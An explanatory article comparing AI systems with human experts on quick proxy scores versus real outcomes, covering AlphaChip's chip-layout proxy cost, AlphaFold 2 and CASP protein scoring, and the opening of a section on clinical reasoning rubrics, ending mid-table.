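Chip layouts are easier to test against outcomes than translations. Software can turn a layout into a finished design and calculate how fast the chip would run and how much power it would use. But this takes hours, so an AI that learns by trying thousands of layouts needs a score that is quicker to compute. Google's AlphaChip, published in 2021, is the best-known system of this kind. It beats human experts on the score it learned from, but in outside tests on large designs, its finished chips were slower and used more power than the experts' chips.

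### What goes into the proxy cost

A large chip contains up to millions of tiny logic circuits, called standard cells, and often hundreds of much bigger blocks, called macros, many of which are memory. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. Badly placed macros make the wires longer, which slows signals and uses more power.

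AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler program spreads clusters of standard cells around them. The system then calculates a proxy cost, and a lower cost earns a higher reward. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by a group at the University of California, San Diego, gives the formula as

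proxy cost = W + λD + γC

where

- W is the estimated wirelength. For each set of points that a wire must connect, the system takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them, so points spread over 300 by 200 micrometres count as 500. It adds these up and rescales the total;
- D is density, the average fullness of the most crowded tenth of the grid cells;
- C is congestion, an estimate of how heavily wires and macros use the routing space, averaged over the worst 5% of values;
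- λ and γ are the weights on density and congestion.

Google has given three different sets of weights for density and congestion. The 2021 paper gives 0.01 for both, the code Google released sets density to 1 and congestion to 0.5, and Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both.

The main claim of the 2021 *Nature* paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues was that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area. This claim didn't rest on proxy cost, so testing it requires finished designs.

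### Six layouts of one processor

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts with human ones in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, extensively revised in 2025). One design was BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores and 220 macros, which they laid out in 45-nanometre technology, an old manufacturing generation. The human layouts came from people at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego, who spent under 12 hours on each design. AlphaChip started from a model Google had trained on 20 blocks of its own chips, then trained on BlackParrot for 64 hours.

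| | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.066 | 0.755 | 1.053 | 0.970 |
| Human | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 |

With both weights at 0.5, AlphaChip's cost is 0.066 + 0.378 + 0.527 = 0.970 (the parts are rounded). The human's cost is 0.054 + 0.579 + 0.630 = 1.263, which is 30% higher.

The human layout led on wirelength by only 0.012 points, while AlphaChip led by 0.305 on the other two components combined. Wirelength has twice the nominal weight of each of the others, but it makes up only 7% of AlphaChip's total because normalisation leaves it on a much smaller scale. If the other two components had the 2021 paper's weights of 0.01, the human layout would win with a score of 0.078 to AlphaChip's 0.084 (lower is better). This comparison isn't quite fair, because AlphaChip would have produced a different layout if it had trained with those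 weights.

Cheng and colleagues then used commercial software to finish the design from each layout. They did the same for layouts from three other methods and from a version of AlphaChip without Google's prior training. The table lists all six in order of proxy cost.

| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength (million µm) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,012.8 |
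| AlphaChip | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,486.5 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203.4 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868.0 |
| Human | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −321.9 |

AlphaChip's finished design needed 28% more wire than the human's and 2% more power. Its timing was also much worse. A signal has to arrive within one tick of the clock, here 1.3 nanoseconds. The latest signal missed that deadline by 0.230 nanoseconds in AlphaChip's design and by 0.097 in the human's. At those delays, AlphaChip's version could run at roughly 650 MHz and the human's at roughly 720, both short of the intended 770.

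So AlphaChip's lower proxy cost on BlackParrot is an artifact of the metric, which keeps falling as crowding decreases, even when there is already enough space. Crowding matters if it leaves too little room for the wires, but the software routed both designs without breaking any manufacturing rules. The extra space in AlphaChip's layout therefore seems to have brought little benefit, while the longer wires did harm.

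Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about accepting changes for the worse. It had the lowest proxy cost and the worst timing of the six, while the human layout had the highest proxy cost and the best timing. A lower proxy cost didn't always come with worse timing. On a 7 nm version of BlackParrot, simulated annealing again had the lowest proxy cost, and its timing was much better than AlphaChip's. Simulated annealing also beat every other method on proxy cost in six of nine tests, so AlphaChip wasn't the best at lowering its own score. On the 45 nm BlackParrot, simulated annealing used 896 processor-hours and AlphaChip used about 21,500, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

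Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with a human on two large designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, which has 324 macros, in three technologies each. AlphaChip had the lower proxy cost in all six cases, but the human's layouts had shorter wires, lower power and better timing every time. AlphaChip's only advantage on a finished design was 0.05% less cell area in one case.

The size of the timing gap is less certain because AlphaChip's results vary a lot between runs. In the 2023 paper, 18 runs on BlackParrot without prior training had an average total negative slack of −1,345.6 ns, with a standard deviation of 914.5 ns. The −1,486.5 ns in the table is therefore fairly typical, but a lucky run might come close to the human's result.

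### The smaller Ariane design

AlphaChip did best against people on Ariane, a processor with 133 identical macros. In the 2023 paper's main comparison, in 45 nm technology, its layout used slightly less power than the human one (828.7 mW against 832.4) and had a better total negative slack (−25.8 ns against −46.8), though its wires were 5% longer. That run was probably lucky, because AlphaChip's average total negative slack over 18 runs was −65.3 ns, worse than the human layout's.

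With Google's pre-trained model, AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires than the human's in two of three technologies but worse total negative slack in all three. Power differed by less than 2%.

Ariane is also a weaker test of placement skill. Macro position matters less on it than on BlackParrot or MemPool Group, so an expert and an AI are more likely to look equal. When the San Diego group randomly swapped macros of the same size in AlphaChip's layouts, Ariane's wire length grew by 16% and its power by 1.5%. For BlackParrot, the increases were 34% and 6.5%. For MemPool Group, the software couldn't finish any of the shuffled designs.

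### Does a lower cost predict a better chip?

The 2023 paper also tested the score on AlphaChip's own layouts. The San Diego group took 15 layouts of Ariane in 45 nm technology, finished each design and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of layout pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Proxy cost had a correlation of 0.257 with routed wirelength, 0.048 with power and 0.048 with total negative slack.

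The 15 layouts form 105 pairs. The layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires in 66 pairs and lower power in 55, so the score predicted power hardly better than a coin toss. With so few layouts, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.19 in either direction, so even the correlation with wire length isn't clearly different from zero.

The study probably makes the score look worse than it is, because all 15 layouts had a proxy cost below 0.9 and correlations usually shrink when a study includes only good cases. Height, for example, helps a great deal in getting into the NBA but is a poor guide to who plays best there. Similarly, proxy cost may separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But a trained system spends much of its effort choosing among decent layouts, and there the score gave little help with power or timing.

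In *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Google's researchers objected to the study. They pointed out that the cut-off of 0.9 excluded most of the results in the paper's own main comparison, and that the test covered a single design in an old technology. They also argued that optimizing a target only loosely related to the goal can still produce good results, as when language models become useful by learning to predict the next word. That is true, but we know language models are useful because people have tested them on tasks other than predicting the next word.

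The updated assessment repeated the study with 30 layouts of Ariane in 7 nm technology, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. The correlations with proxy cost were 0.402 for wirelength, 0.320 for power and 0.090 for total negative slack. The first two are too large to put down to chance, so proxy cost carries some information about wirelength and power, but it carries almost none about timing. Both studies compared AlphaChip's layouts only with one another, and a human layout can have a high proxy cost for reasons that don't hurt the chip.

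### Google's objections and the new tests

Goldie and colleagues complained more broadly that the San Diego group hadn't run their method properly in 2023. The group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip blocks first. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo before it had ever seen a game. The group had also used 26 programs to collect training experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. It had stopped training too early on several designs, and its 45 nm and 12 nm technologies were much older than those in Google's chips.

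Pre-training does matter. On BlackParrot, the version with Google's pre-trained model used 31% less wire than the version trained from scratch, although its total negative slack was somewhat worse. But the human still did better than the pre-trained version on every measure of the finished design.

Cheng and colleagues also raised the number of collecting programs from 26 to 256 and doubled the length of training to 400 rounds. On the largest designs, they restarted runs that failed to settle. They kept 8 graphics processors because Google researchers had recommended that number in a 2022 paper. The same paper indicated that more collecting programs speed up training without improving the result. As a check, they ran AlphaChip on Ariane in 7 nm technology, Google's only public test case. It reached a proxy cost of 0.761, compared with 0.787 for Google's reference run, which is good evidence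 that they ran the system competently.

Cheng and colleagues only partly answered the objection about old technology. With an academic 7 nm design kit, the human again beat AlphaChip on BlackParrot, with 6.5 million µm of wire against AlphaChip's 8.9 million and a total negative slack of −356.6 ns against −1,448.6 ns. But an academic kit may not reproduce all the difficulties of a real factory process. Google's public test case comes from a real 7 nm process, but its files lack the information needed to finish the design, so they could compare only estimated wirelength. On that measure, AlphaChip and the human were within 1% of each other.

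Cheng and colleagues set the weights on density and congestion to 0.5 throughout, but Goldie and colleagues said these weights should probably change for older technologies. If they are right, a lower proxy cost means a better chip only after someone has tuned the weights for the technology. The main comparison also left out a newer option that places the standard cells with a better program, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the 2021 claim. Google now recommends that option, so AlphaChip's current results could be better than these.

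The dispute became bitter. Another group at Google wrote a paper in 2022 claiming that simulated annealing did better, and an internal committee found that the paper's data didn't support its conclusions. Igor Markov, who co-wrote the paper, later published a critique that alleged scientific misconduct. Goldie and colleagues deny this, and note that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They report that *Nature* investigated, sent their own paper through a second review and found little to correct. *Nature* published an addendum in September 2024. This history helps to explain why each side is so reluctant to accept the other's experiments, but it isn't evidence of whose layouts make better chips.

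### Chips in production

Google's best evidence is that it builds chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and reports their use in three generations of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the first of these, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, plus 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. The chip company MediaTek has also extended the method for its own designs.

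It would be strange for Google to put bad layouts into chips that its whole AI business depends on, and Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust the method. So AlphaChip's layouts are very probably good enough for these chips, and may well be better than the team would have drawn. It is hard to tell how much better, because nobody has built the same chip with human layouts for comparison.

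Google also ran a blind test in 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then by commercial tools. It beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. This is the right kind of test because the engineers judged outcomes without knowing who or what had made each layout.

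Outsiders can't check it, however, because the TPU designs and the human layouts that AlphaChip competed against are secret. Software licences also prohibit Google from publishing comparisons with the commercial tools. Google DeepMind has published a chart of how much shorter AlphaChip's wires were than the TPU team's, but wirelength is only one part of a layout's quality. According to Cheng and colleagues, no outside group had published a successful reproduction of the 2021 results by November 2025.

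The two sides disagree about whether the code is public. Goldie and colleagues say that all the code for the learning method is open. But Google supplies the programs that calculate proxy cost and place the standard cells in compiled form, so outsiders can run them but not read them. Cheng and colleagues, the San Diego group, had to disguise their 12 nm results to protect a manufacturer's data. Goldie and colleagues also complained that the San Diego group had not sent them its 45 nm files after more than ten requests. Cheng and colleagues say that all the data and scripts for their updated paper are now public.

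Both sides could be right about their own chips. Google trains AlphaChip on earlier TPU blocks and uses it on later ones, which probably resemble the earlier ones more than BlackParrot does. The human baselines also differ, since one is Google's TPU engineers and the other is volunteers who spent less than 12 hours on a design. AlphaChip is probably useful inside Google, but the tests that outsiders can inspect have not supported the general claim that its layouts match or beat human experts on all key metrics.

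### ChiPBench and better predictors

Other AI placement methods share AlphaChip's problem. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2025), Wang, Geng and colleagues introduced ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits with an open-source process for finishing each design. They tested six AI placement methods and called the final performance, power and area "unsatisfactory". They blamed neglected factors such as the regularity of the layout and the flow of data through the chip.

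*PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that all six did worse than Hier-RTLMP, a conventional program that uses the design's structure and data flow. ChiPBench compares AI with software rather than with people, so it can't be used to judge whether AI beats experts. But it does show that the mismatch between quick scores and finished chips is common.

Chen and Han then measured how early a designer can predict the final timing. They made 20 layouts for each of ten ChiPBench circuits and compared the ranking at each stage with the ranking by worst slack in the finished design.

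| Measurement | Average rank correlation with final timing | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Timing estimate before the clock wiring | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock wiring | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing, a rough plan of the wires | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing, the finished design | 1 (by definition) | 3.70 |

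Wirelength did not predict timing, even though long wires slow signals down. A likely reason is that a chip's speed depends on its slowest path, while total wirelength includes the wires on every path. A rough routing plan, however, produced a ranking close to the final one in about 12 minutes instead of almost four hours.

Chen and Han used 5,000 such plans to train a neural network that predicts timing from a layout, then used its predictions to guide a placement program. On five circuits that the network hadn't trained on, the resulting designs had 22% less worst negative slack and 51% less total negative slack than those from Hier-RTLMP, with nearly the same power. These timing gains are real because Chen and Han measured them on finished designs. However, three of the five circuits were related to circuits in the training set, and the improvements on the other two were smaller, at 15%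 and 38%.

The new predictor is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. When Chen and Han used it to refine one layout step by step, the true timing improved for about 20 steps and then began to worsen, because the layout no longer resembled those in the network's training data. The loss was small, but it shows why even a good predictor needs regular checks against finished designs.

Wirelength estimates can be useful if the designer cares about wirelength itself. *EGGPlacer* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two such estimates with the final routed wirelength on the 20 ChiPBench circuits. An estimate from the same software that later finished the design had a rank correlation of 0.918 with the final wirelength, while one from a different program had 0.660, although the two programs use similar mathematics. Estimates that ignored the standard cells did much worse. The two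 methods that ranked best on macro-only wirelength had the longest routed wirelength on average.

*Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement* (2026) describes a system that learns human experts' habits, such as keeping macros near the edge and grouping related ones. It also copies how experts revise a layout after seeing the finished design's timing. Proxy cost doesn't directly reward any of this, which may be why people did well on BlackParrot despite such a poor score.

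### The 2026 placement contest

Proxy cost remains popular despite these results. In 2026 the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the chip-software company Partcl held a contest that ranked entries by average proxy cost, with both weights at 0.5, on 17 old IBM designs. In 2023 the San Diego group had reported that it couldn't run commercial design tools on these designs because some of the design files were malformed.

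The winning team, Archgen, reached an average of 0.9507. Naveen Venkat explains in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* that wirelength soon became a minor part of the score. In a late version it made up about 8% of the total, so the team concentrated on density and congestion. At one stage its program gave congestion five times the official weight when choosing which changes to try. This was a sensible way to win within the rules, but it optimized the layouts for the same score components that had given AlphaChip its misleading lead on BlackParrot.

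The organisers knew proxy cost was not enough. According to Partcl's *macro place challenge 2026*, the top seven entries would go through a full design process on 45 nm circuits, including one or two hidden ones. The $20,000 grand prize depended on timing and area in the finished designs, and an entry couldn't win if its timing was worse than both baseline methods on any design. This second round properly tests outcomes, but only for entries whose proxy cost is low enough to reach it. On BlackParrot, the human layout had the best timing of the six and the highest proxy cost, so a team that placed macros the same way would probably have been eliminated in the first round.

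## Protein structure: a better score and better science

AlphaChip's proxy cost is an estimate calculated from the layout itself, whereas the score used in protein structure prediction competitions compares each prediction with a laboratory measurement. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, beat the best expert groups on that score by a wide margin. Laboratories soon used its predictions to solve structures they had previously been unable to solve.

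A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Laboratories can work out the shape by firing X-rays at protein crystals, imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope (cryo-EM) or using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), but a single structure can take months or years. Finding the order of the residues is much cheaper, so biologists have long wanted to calculate the shape from that sequence.

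### How CASP tests predictions

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested such calculations every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the protein's sequence before publishing the structure. Groups around the world each submit up to five predicted structures, and assessors compare them with the laboratory's. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes blind testing and independent assessment as core parts of the design. Under the rules for the latest round (CASP, 2026), assessors can't compete in the area they judge.

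Groups enter as automatic servers or as expert groups. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, a server has to submit its predictions within 72 hours, without human help or access to other groups' predictions. Expert groups get two weeks for most proteins and can study the servers' predictions first.

Expert groups at CASP predict protein structures with software, much of it their own, and use their knowledge of biology to choose and correct its output. The human baseline therefore comes from specialists with good tools and plenty of time, and is much stronger than SuperGLUE's, which comes mostly from crowdworkers.

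### Calculating GDT_TS

CASP's best-known score, the Global Distance Test Total Score or GDT_TS, measures how many residues a prediction puts in the right place. Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far apart the two positions of each residue are, using one carbon atom per residue. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the definition, which amounts to

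GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart.

Suppose a protein has 50 residues, and a prediction places 30 of them within 1 Å, 40 within 2 Å, 46 within 4 Å and 49 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 98, so the GDT_TS is 82.5.

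The four components overlap because a residue within 1 Å is also within 2, 4 and 8 Å, so a residue gets full credit within 1 Å, three-quarters between 1 and 2 Å, half between 2 and 4 Å, a quarter between 4 and 8 Å, and none beyond that. The last of the 50 residues could be 9 Å or 90 Å out of place without changing the score. The older root-mean-square distance squares the errors, so one misplaced end of the chain can ruin the result for an otherwise excellent prediction.

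Some proteins are harder than others, so CASP standardises the scores before adding them up:

z = (x − m)/s

where x is a group's score on one protein, m is the average of all groups' scores on it, and s is their standard deviation. If the groups averaged 60 on the protein above with a standard deviation of 12, the prediction that scored 82.5 would have a z-score of 1.9. A group's total is the sum of its z-scores. CASP also divides some large proteins into parts and scores each part separately, because a small error in the angle between two parts can put half the protein in the wrong place.

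### AlphaFold 2 against the experts

At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts in the range of experimental structures. Even on the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, which means it got most details right. The second-best predictions for those proteins scored below 60, so little more than the overall shape was right.

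*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports a total z-score of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the closest of its 145 competitors. The runner-up was an expert group from the laboratory of David Baker, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

A z-score depends on how much the other groups' scores vary, so these totals don't mean that AlphaFold 2 was more than twice as accurate as Baker's group. The TM-score, another measure of how well two structures match, runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change with the other entrants. The table gives average TM-scores from *Protein Structure Prediction*.

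| | All 87 targets | 22 with a close relative of known structure | 23 with no useful relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Baker's expert group | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Best server listed | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

On the easiest targets, Baker's group did no better than the server. AlphaFold 2's lead over the experts was 0.11 on those targets and 0.23 on the hardest ones, where there was more room to improve.

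DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as an expert group, so its staff could intervene, but they rarely did. The lead came almost entirely from the software, because a handful of corrections can't explain such a large lead across so many proteins.

The score was also hard to inflate. AlphaFold 2 could not have learned the answers in training, because the laboratories had not published them. A rater's taste could not affect the result, because software compared positions in space. The four components all measure the same quality at different levels of strictness, so a prediction can't make up for misplaced residues with an unrelated strength, whereas the AI's completeness made up for its poor brevity in the earlier example of written reports.

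The choice of proteins probably made the test harder than ordinary use. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that CASP picks targets that challenge current methods, and that a newly solved structure chosen at random would usually be easier to predict.

### From predictions to solved structures

One CASP14 protein provided an unusually good outcome test. Predictions from a group known to the assessors only as number 427 had astonished them. One assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that it was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". A laboratory in Germany then offered a microbial receptor protein whose structure it had not managed to solve, although it had X-ray data from crystals. Since nobody knew the structure, nobody could have leaked it.

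X-ray data record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction. To reconstruct the structure, researchers also need the phases (the timing of the waves), which the data don't include. A good enough prediction of the structure can supply a first estimate of the phases, but if the prediction is badly wrong, the reconstruction usually fails. Andrei Lupas, who led the laboratory, told *Nature* in 2020 that AlphaFold 2's prediction had given the group the structure in half an hour, after a decade of trying. That prediction had a GDT_TS of around 80, while the next-best groups' predictions scored around 55.

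*AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes another check, which compared AlphaFold 2's predictions for three CASP14 proteins with raw NMR data. For two of the proteins, the predictions fitted the data at least as well as the laboratories' own structures did. One prediction also helped researchers to reanalyse the data and produce a better experimental structure. GDT_TS can therefore underrate a prediction when the error is in the experimental structure used to score it. For the third protein, which moves a great deal, the laboratory's structure fitted better.

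AlphaFold 2's rivals also improved once they could use it. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups produced at least one successful prediction for 31% of protein complexes (several chains bound together) in 2020 and for 90% in 2022, after DeepMind had released a version for complexes. According to *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, more than 60 groups shared in the improvement, including some that had never attempted such a task. These gains on new proteins show that AlphaFold's usefulness was not limited to DeepMind's own entries.

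DeepMind also published a huge number of predictions. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* mentions models covering the proteins of 48 organisms, and the public database later grew to more than 200 million proteins. In May 2026, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, a different system, ESMFold2, produced an even larger atlas. But the number of predictions doesn't show how many are right, and most of these proteins have no experimental structure to check against.

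### What GDT_TS leaves out

AlphaFold gives a confidence rating for each residue, which helps users decide what to trust. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with 102 maps of where the electrons are in protein crystals in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). The average correlation with the map was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the structures laboratories had published. Many predictions matched very closely, but some parts with very high confidence ratings were wrong, either in the position of a whole section or in local details.

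The comparison somewhat favours the published structures, because laboratories had fitted them to data from the same crystals. Still, an error that hardly affects GDT_TS can matter to someone designing a drug. If every residue were 0.9 Å out of place, the GDT_TS would be a perfect 100. The score is also calculated from only one atom per residue, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the side chains, which stick out from the chain and often hold a drug in place.

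GDT_TS compares a prediction with one shape of one chain, but many proteins change shape, work in groups or bind other molecules. CASP has separate tests for predicting these features. The table shows results from the 2024 contest, CASP16, reported by Zhang and colleagues and by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

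| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT_TS above 90 for the best prediction of each target |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups highly accurate on slightly more than half of 40 targets |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Best group successful on just over 60% of 8 targets |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer system |
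| RNA with no similar known structure | Almost all predictions poor |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | High accuracy for a previously unknown shape on 1 of 10 targets |

The small-molecule result shows how much a pass mark can matter. Researchers in that field usually count a prediction as a success if the error is below 2.5 Å, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists choosing which compound to make next need an error of about 1 Å. Roughly half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met that stricter standard.

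In drug design, structural accuracy is itself a proxy, because a chemist can't tell how tightly a drug will bind even from a correct structure. When groups predicted binding strength, their best rank correlation with the measured values was only 0.42, and giving them the experimental structures did not improve it.

Proteins that change shape are also a problem. One CASP16 target was a virus protein with an open and a closed form. The organisers asked for both, but Zhang and colleagues found that most predictions for either form looked like the open one. A high GDT_TS on the open form would not have revealed this.

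### Near the ceiling for single proteins

The best scores for single proteins have barely moved since 2020. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched proteins of similar difficulty from the 2022 and 2024 contests. They used GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS that halves each distance cutoff, to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The best predictions averaged 80.8 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024, a difference that chance could easily explain.

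Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that scores stopped rising because most predictions are already as close to the experimental structures as experimental uncertainty allows, rather than because the methods stopped improving. Yuan and colleagues found some support for this, because predictions agreed less well with lower-quality experimental structures. This evidence is not conclusive, since a protein that is hard to measure may also be hard to predict.

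The best result across all groups overstates what one user can expect. In 2024, at least one group got the basic fold right for every target, but each group came close to the best prediction for only about a fifth of the targets. Groups could also submit five predictions per target, and the main ranking used the best one. A user with no experimental structure has to choose without knowing which prediction is best. Many leading groups did only slightly better than chance at putting their best prediction first. The most successful group did so for 30 of 74 targets, or 41%, compared with 20% for guessing.

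When Yuan and colleagues ranked groups on their first choices alone, the AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place, with no significant gap between it and the winner. On single proteins, a biologist using the public server would have done nearly as well as one with an expert group's help.

### Where experts still help

Expert groups used to beat servers routinely. In 2022, servers took two of the top three places for single proteins. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* says this had never happened in any prediction category. In 2024, a server from the Yang laboratory had the highest GDT_TS of any entry.

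Experts can still spot errors that the software makes repeatedly. One 2024 target was part of the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. Automatic systems tended to bend this long protein, but biologists know that such tails are usually straight. The MULTICOM team therefore predicted it in three overlapping pieces, which each came out straight, and joined them. The resulting structure was much better than the team's earlier, bent one.

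For protein complexes, the expert entry from the Kihara laboratory also beat the laboratory's own server. *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* reports average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.626 for the expert entry and 0.542 for the server. The expert entry was ahead on 21 of 33 targets, but it also used AlphaFold 3 and better sequence data, which the server did not, so human judgement may explain little of the gap. The expert entry beat the AlphaFold 3 server on only 17 of the 33 targets.

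Experts' clearest remaining advantage was in RNA and DNA. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* found that servers had improved but still trailed expert groups. The best RNA group combined AlphaFold 3 with an older physics-based method. The best group on antibodies also relied on an older method, docking, which tries many ways of fitting two molecules together, and used AlphaFold mainly to refine the results. With only eight antibody targets, it is too early to call this a breakthrough.

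### New scoring rules and CASP17

As the leading groups' predictions became more alike, the assessors had to make finer distinctions. Yuan and colleagues combined nine measures to score the 2024 predictions for single proteins. Three of them each counted for a sixth of the total: GDT_HA, the accuracy of a group's own confidence ratings, and an estimate of how much the prediction would help a laboratory solve a crystal structure. Because of the last measure, the score partly reflects a prediction's expected usefulness in the laboratory.

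Dropping any one of the nine measures hardly changed the ranking, because most of them are closely correlated. But a measure of physical plausibility, which checks for problems like atoms that are too close together, had almost no correlation with accuracy. Yuan and colleagues kept its weight at a sixteenth, and a larger weight would have changed the ranking substantially.

They also chose how heavily to penalize bad predictions. CASP assessors often count every negative z-score as 0, but Yuan and colleagues let z-scores fall as low as −2. Suppose one group scores 2 and −2 on two proteins, while another scores 0.5 on both. The first group wins 2 to 1 if negative scores count as 0, but loses 1 to 0 if the floor is −2. The stricter rule makes sense now that most predictions are good and users mainly need to avoid the occasional bad one.

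In part of the 2024 contest, groups had to work out how many copies of each chain a complex contained. The usual scoring software looked for the best match to the real complex and ignored any extra chains, so a group could have raised its score by putting several guesses into one file. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by also checking whether everything in the prediction appeared in the real complex. For antibodies, they counted only the contact between the antibody and its target, because the contacts within each are easy to predict and could hide a failure to predict the contact between them.

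For the 2026 contest, CASP17, the organisers sought even harder targets. In their call for targets, they told laboratories that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could predict it well. They asked for antibody complexes, RNA, drug-like molecules and proteins with several shapes. Average scores could therefore fall in 2026 even if every method has improved.

By June, 195 expert groups and 74 servers had registered, according to CASP. The first results came out around the conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among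 their answers.

The supercomputing centre was reporting on its own team, and it gave only rankings. First place in immune complexes could mean that the team has largely solved the antibody problem, or only that it failed less often than its rivals. The accuracy of the individual predictions will matter more to drug designers than the ranking does.

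## Doctors outscored on clinical reasoning rubrics

Clinical reasoning is harder to score than the protein structure predictions in CASP, which assessors can compare with measured structures, because two good doctors can work through a case differently and both treat the patient well. Medical educators therefore grade open-ended answers with rubrics, lists of criteria with points. Language models now outscore doctors on several of these rubrics, sometimes by a large margin.

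The best-known results come from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in 2026. They ran six experiments, mostly with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The *Science* version drops the word "superhuman" but still concludes that the model did better than doctors overall.

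### The ten-point reasoning score

One experiment used the Revised-IDEA score, or R-IDEA, which grades a written explanation in four parts:

- a summary of the patient's problem (0 to 4 points);
- a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain it, with a commitment to the likeliest (0 to 2);
- the reasons for the leading diagnosis (0 to 2);
- the reasoning about the alternatives (0 to 2).

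Doctors in New York developed R-IDEA to give trainees feedback on their hospital notes. Three raters agreed closely on the notes they all scored, and the average score was 5.75. But the raters couldn't see the patients' full records, so they judged whether a note showed reasoning, without checking that the reasoning was right. The developers also didn't test whether higher scores were associated with better care, whereas researchers had tested MELD against patients' deaths.

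Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 20 virtual cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching programme. Each case has four stages, from the first complaint to the test results, so the model gave 80 answers. The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from an earlier study of the same cases, which Mitchell (2024) describes in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*.

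| | Perfect scores | Median score |
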